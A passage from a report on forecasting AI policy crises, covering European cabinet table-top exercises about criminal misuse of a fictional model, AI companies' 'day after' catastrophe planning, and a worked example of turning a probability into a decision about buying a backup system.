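Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran a similar exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

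The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had been wrong to back it. To protect infrastructure, they proposed measures such as restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems. They also wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and their own capacity to test models.

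These debates are a reason to raise the first-week probability of "none" in an ally's row, at least until governments agree on such thresholds. They also suggest that a government that has invested public money in an AI company will hesitate longer before restricting it.

#### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies have also begun to rehearse for a crisis. An October Axios article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They considered a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water the most likely event. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

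According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI. They also expect a shutdown to be difficult, because the economy depends heavily on AI construction and anyone can already download capable models. A rehearsal can reasonably start from one assumption about Congress, but a company that prepares only for that case has in effect given it a probability of 100%. In a response table, the row for Congress would also have to include the possibilities that it passes no legislation or that it requires an off switch for advanced AI, which has some support in both parties.

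The companies are also trying to influence the outcome. Much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. An outside forecaster should account for that lobbying when filling in the row for Congress.

### From a probability to a decision

Accurate forecasts can still go unused. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by the American foreign policy think tank fp21, cites a study that found policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from the US intelligence community's tournament and a similar effort. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, has held a competition in turning forecasts into policy advice, which is closer to what an official needs than a contest judged by Brier scores.

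The simplest way to turn a probability into advice is to compare it with the cost of preparing. Suppose a European manufacturer runs its factories with an American frontier model. Losing access would cost it $1 million. A backup system costs $50,000 and would prevent 80% of that loss, or $800,000. The backup is worth buying if

probability of losing access > cost of preparing / loss prevented = 50,000 / 800,000 = 6.25%.

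The invented row gives a 10% chance of an order binding US AI companies within 30 days of the accusation. If any such order would cut off the manufacturer's access, the manufacturer should buy the backup, even though it probably won't need it. But an order that only imposed new security rules would leave its access alone. If there were a 50% chance that an order would be of this kind, the chance of losing access would be 5%, which is too low to make the backup worth buying.

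Timing matters even more, because the 10% applies only after the accusation. Before then, the manufacturer also has to consider the probability of the accusation itself, which was 4% a year in an earlier example. This again assumes that any order would cut the manufacturer off.

| When it decides | Chance of losing access | Expected saving | Buy the backup for $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the accusation | 10% | $80,000 | Yes |
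| Before it, counting only this trigger | 4% × 10% = 0.4% a year | $3,200 | No |
| Before it, counting every possible cause | 8% a year (invented) | $64,000 | Yes |

The last line shows why one table is not enough to judge a precaution. The order against Fable had nothing to do with stolen weights, but a backup would have been just as useful then. A precaution that works against many kinds of crisis can be worth buying even when no single trigger justifies it.

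If an accusation were the only concern, the manufacturer would do best to wait for one before buying the backup, but only if it could set up the backup in a few days. If setup takes six weeks, an order could easily come first, so the manufacturer could pay a supplier to keep a system ready for quick installation. That readiness is worth up to $1,200 a year, because there is a 4% chance of an accusation each year and buying the backup after one has an expected net gain of $80,000 − $50,000 = $30,000.

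The manufacturer only needs to know whether the probability is above 6.25%. Of the three forecasters who gave 4%, 8% and 40%, only the one who gave 4% would advise against buying the backup after an accusation. The manufacturer can therefore ignore the gap between 8% and 40% and ask the first forecaster what the other two have missed. If losing $1 million would bankrupt the company, it should use a lower threshold.

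### Matching the method to the problem

The right method depends mostly on how soon the decision is due and whether anything similar has happened before.

| Time available | Precedents | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Some | Decide what to do now | One analyst's table, starting from base rates |
| Hours or days | None | Decide what to do now | A short list of responses, rough probabilities, and precautions that help in most cases |
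| One to four weeks | Some | Support a decision that others will question | A table from a documented panel |
| One to three months | Few | Predict one actor's critical choice | Structured analogies, or a role-play repeated many times |
| One to three months | Few | Find out whether a plan would work | A crisis exercise with the people who would carry it out |
| Six months or more | None | Choose a strategy for several years | Scenarios without probabilities, then forecast questions about the early signs |

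An organization with a year to prepare can use several of these methods in sequence. For the invented theft, it might begin with scenarios about who would steal a model and why, to supply the hidden causes. An exercise for its own managers would add responses that the scenarios missed and show which preparations take longest. An expert panel could then fill in the table, and the organization could decide in advance what probabilities would justify each precaution. On the day of an accusation, one analyst would only have to update the probabilities and check which thresholds they had crossed.
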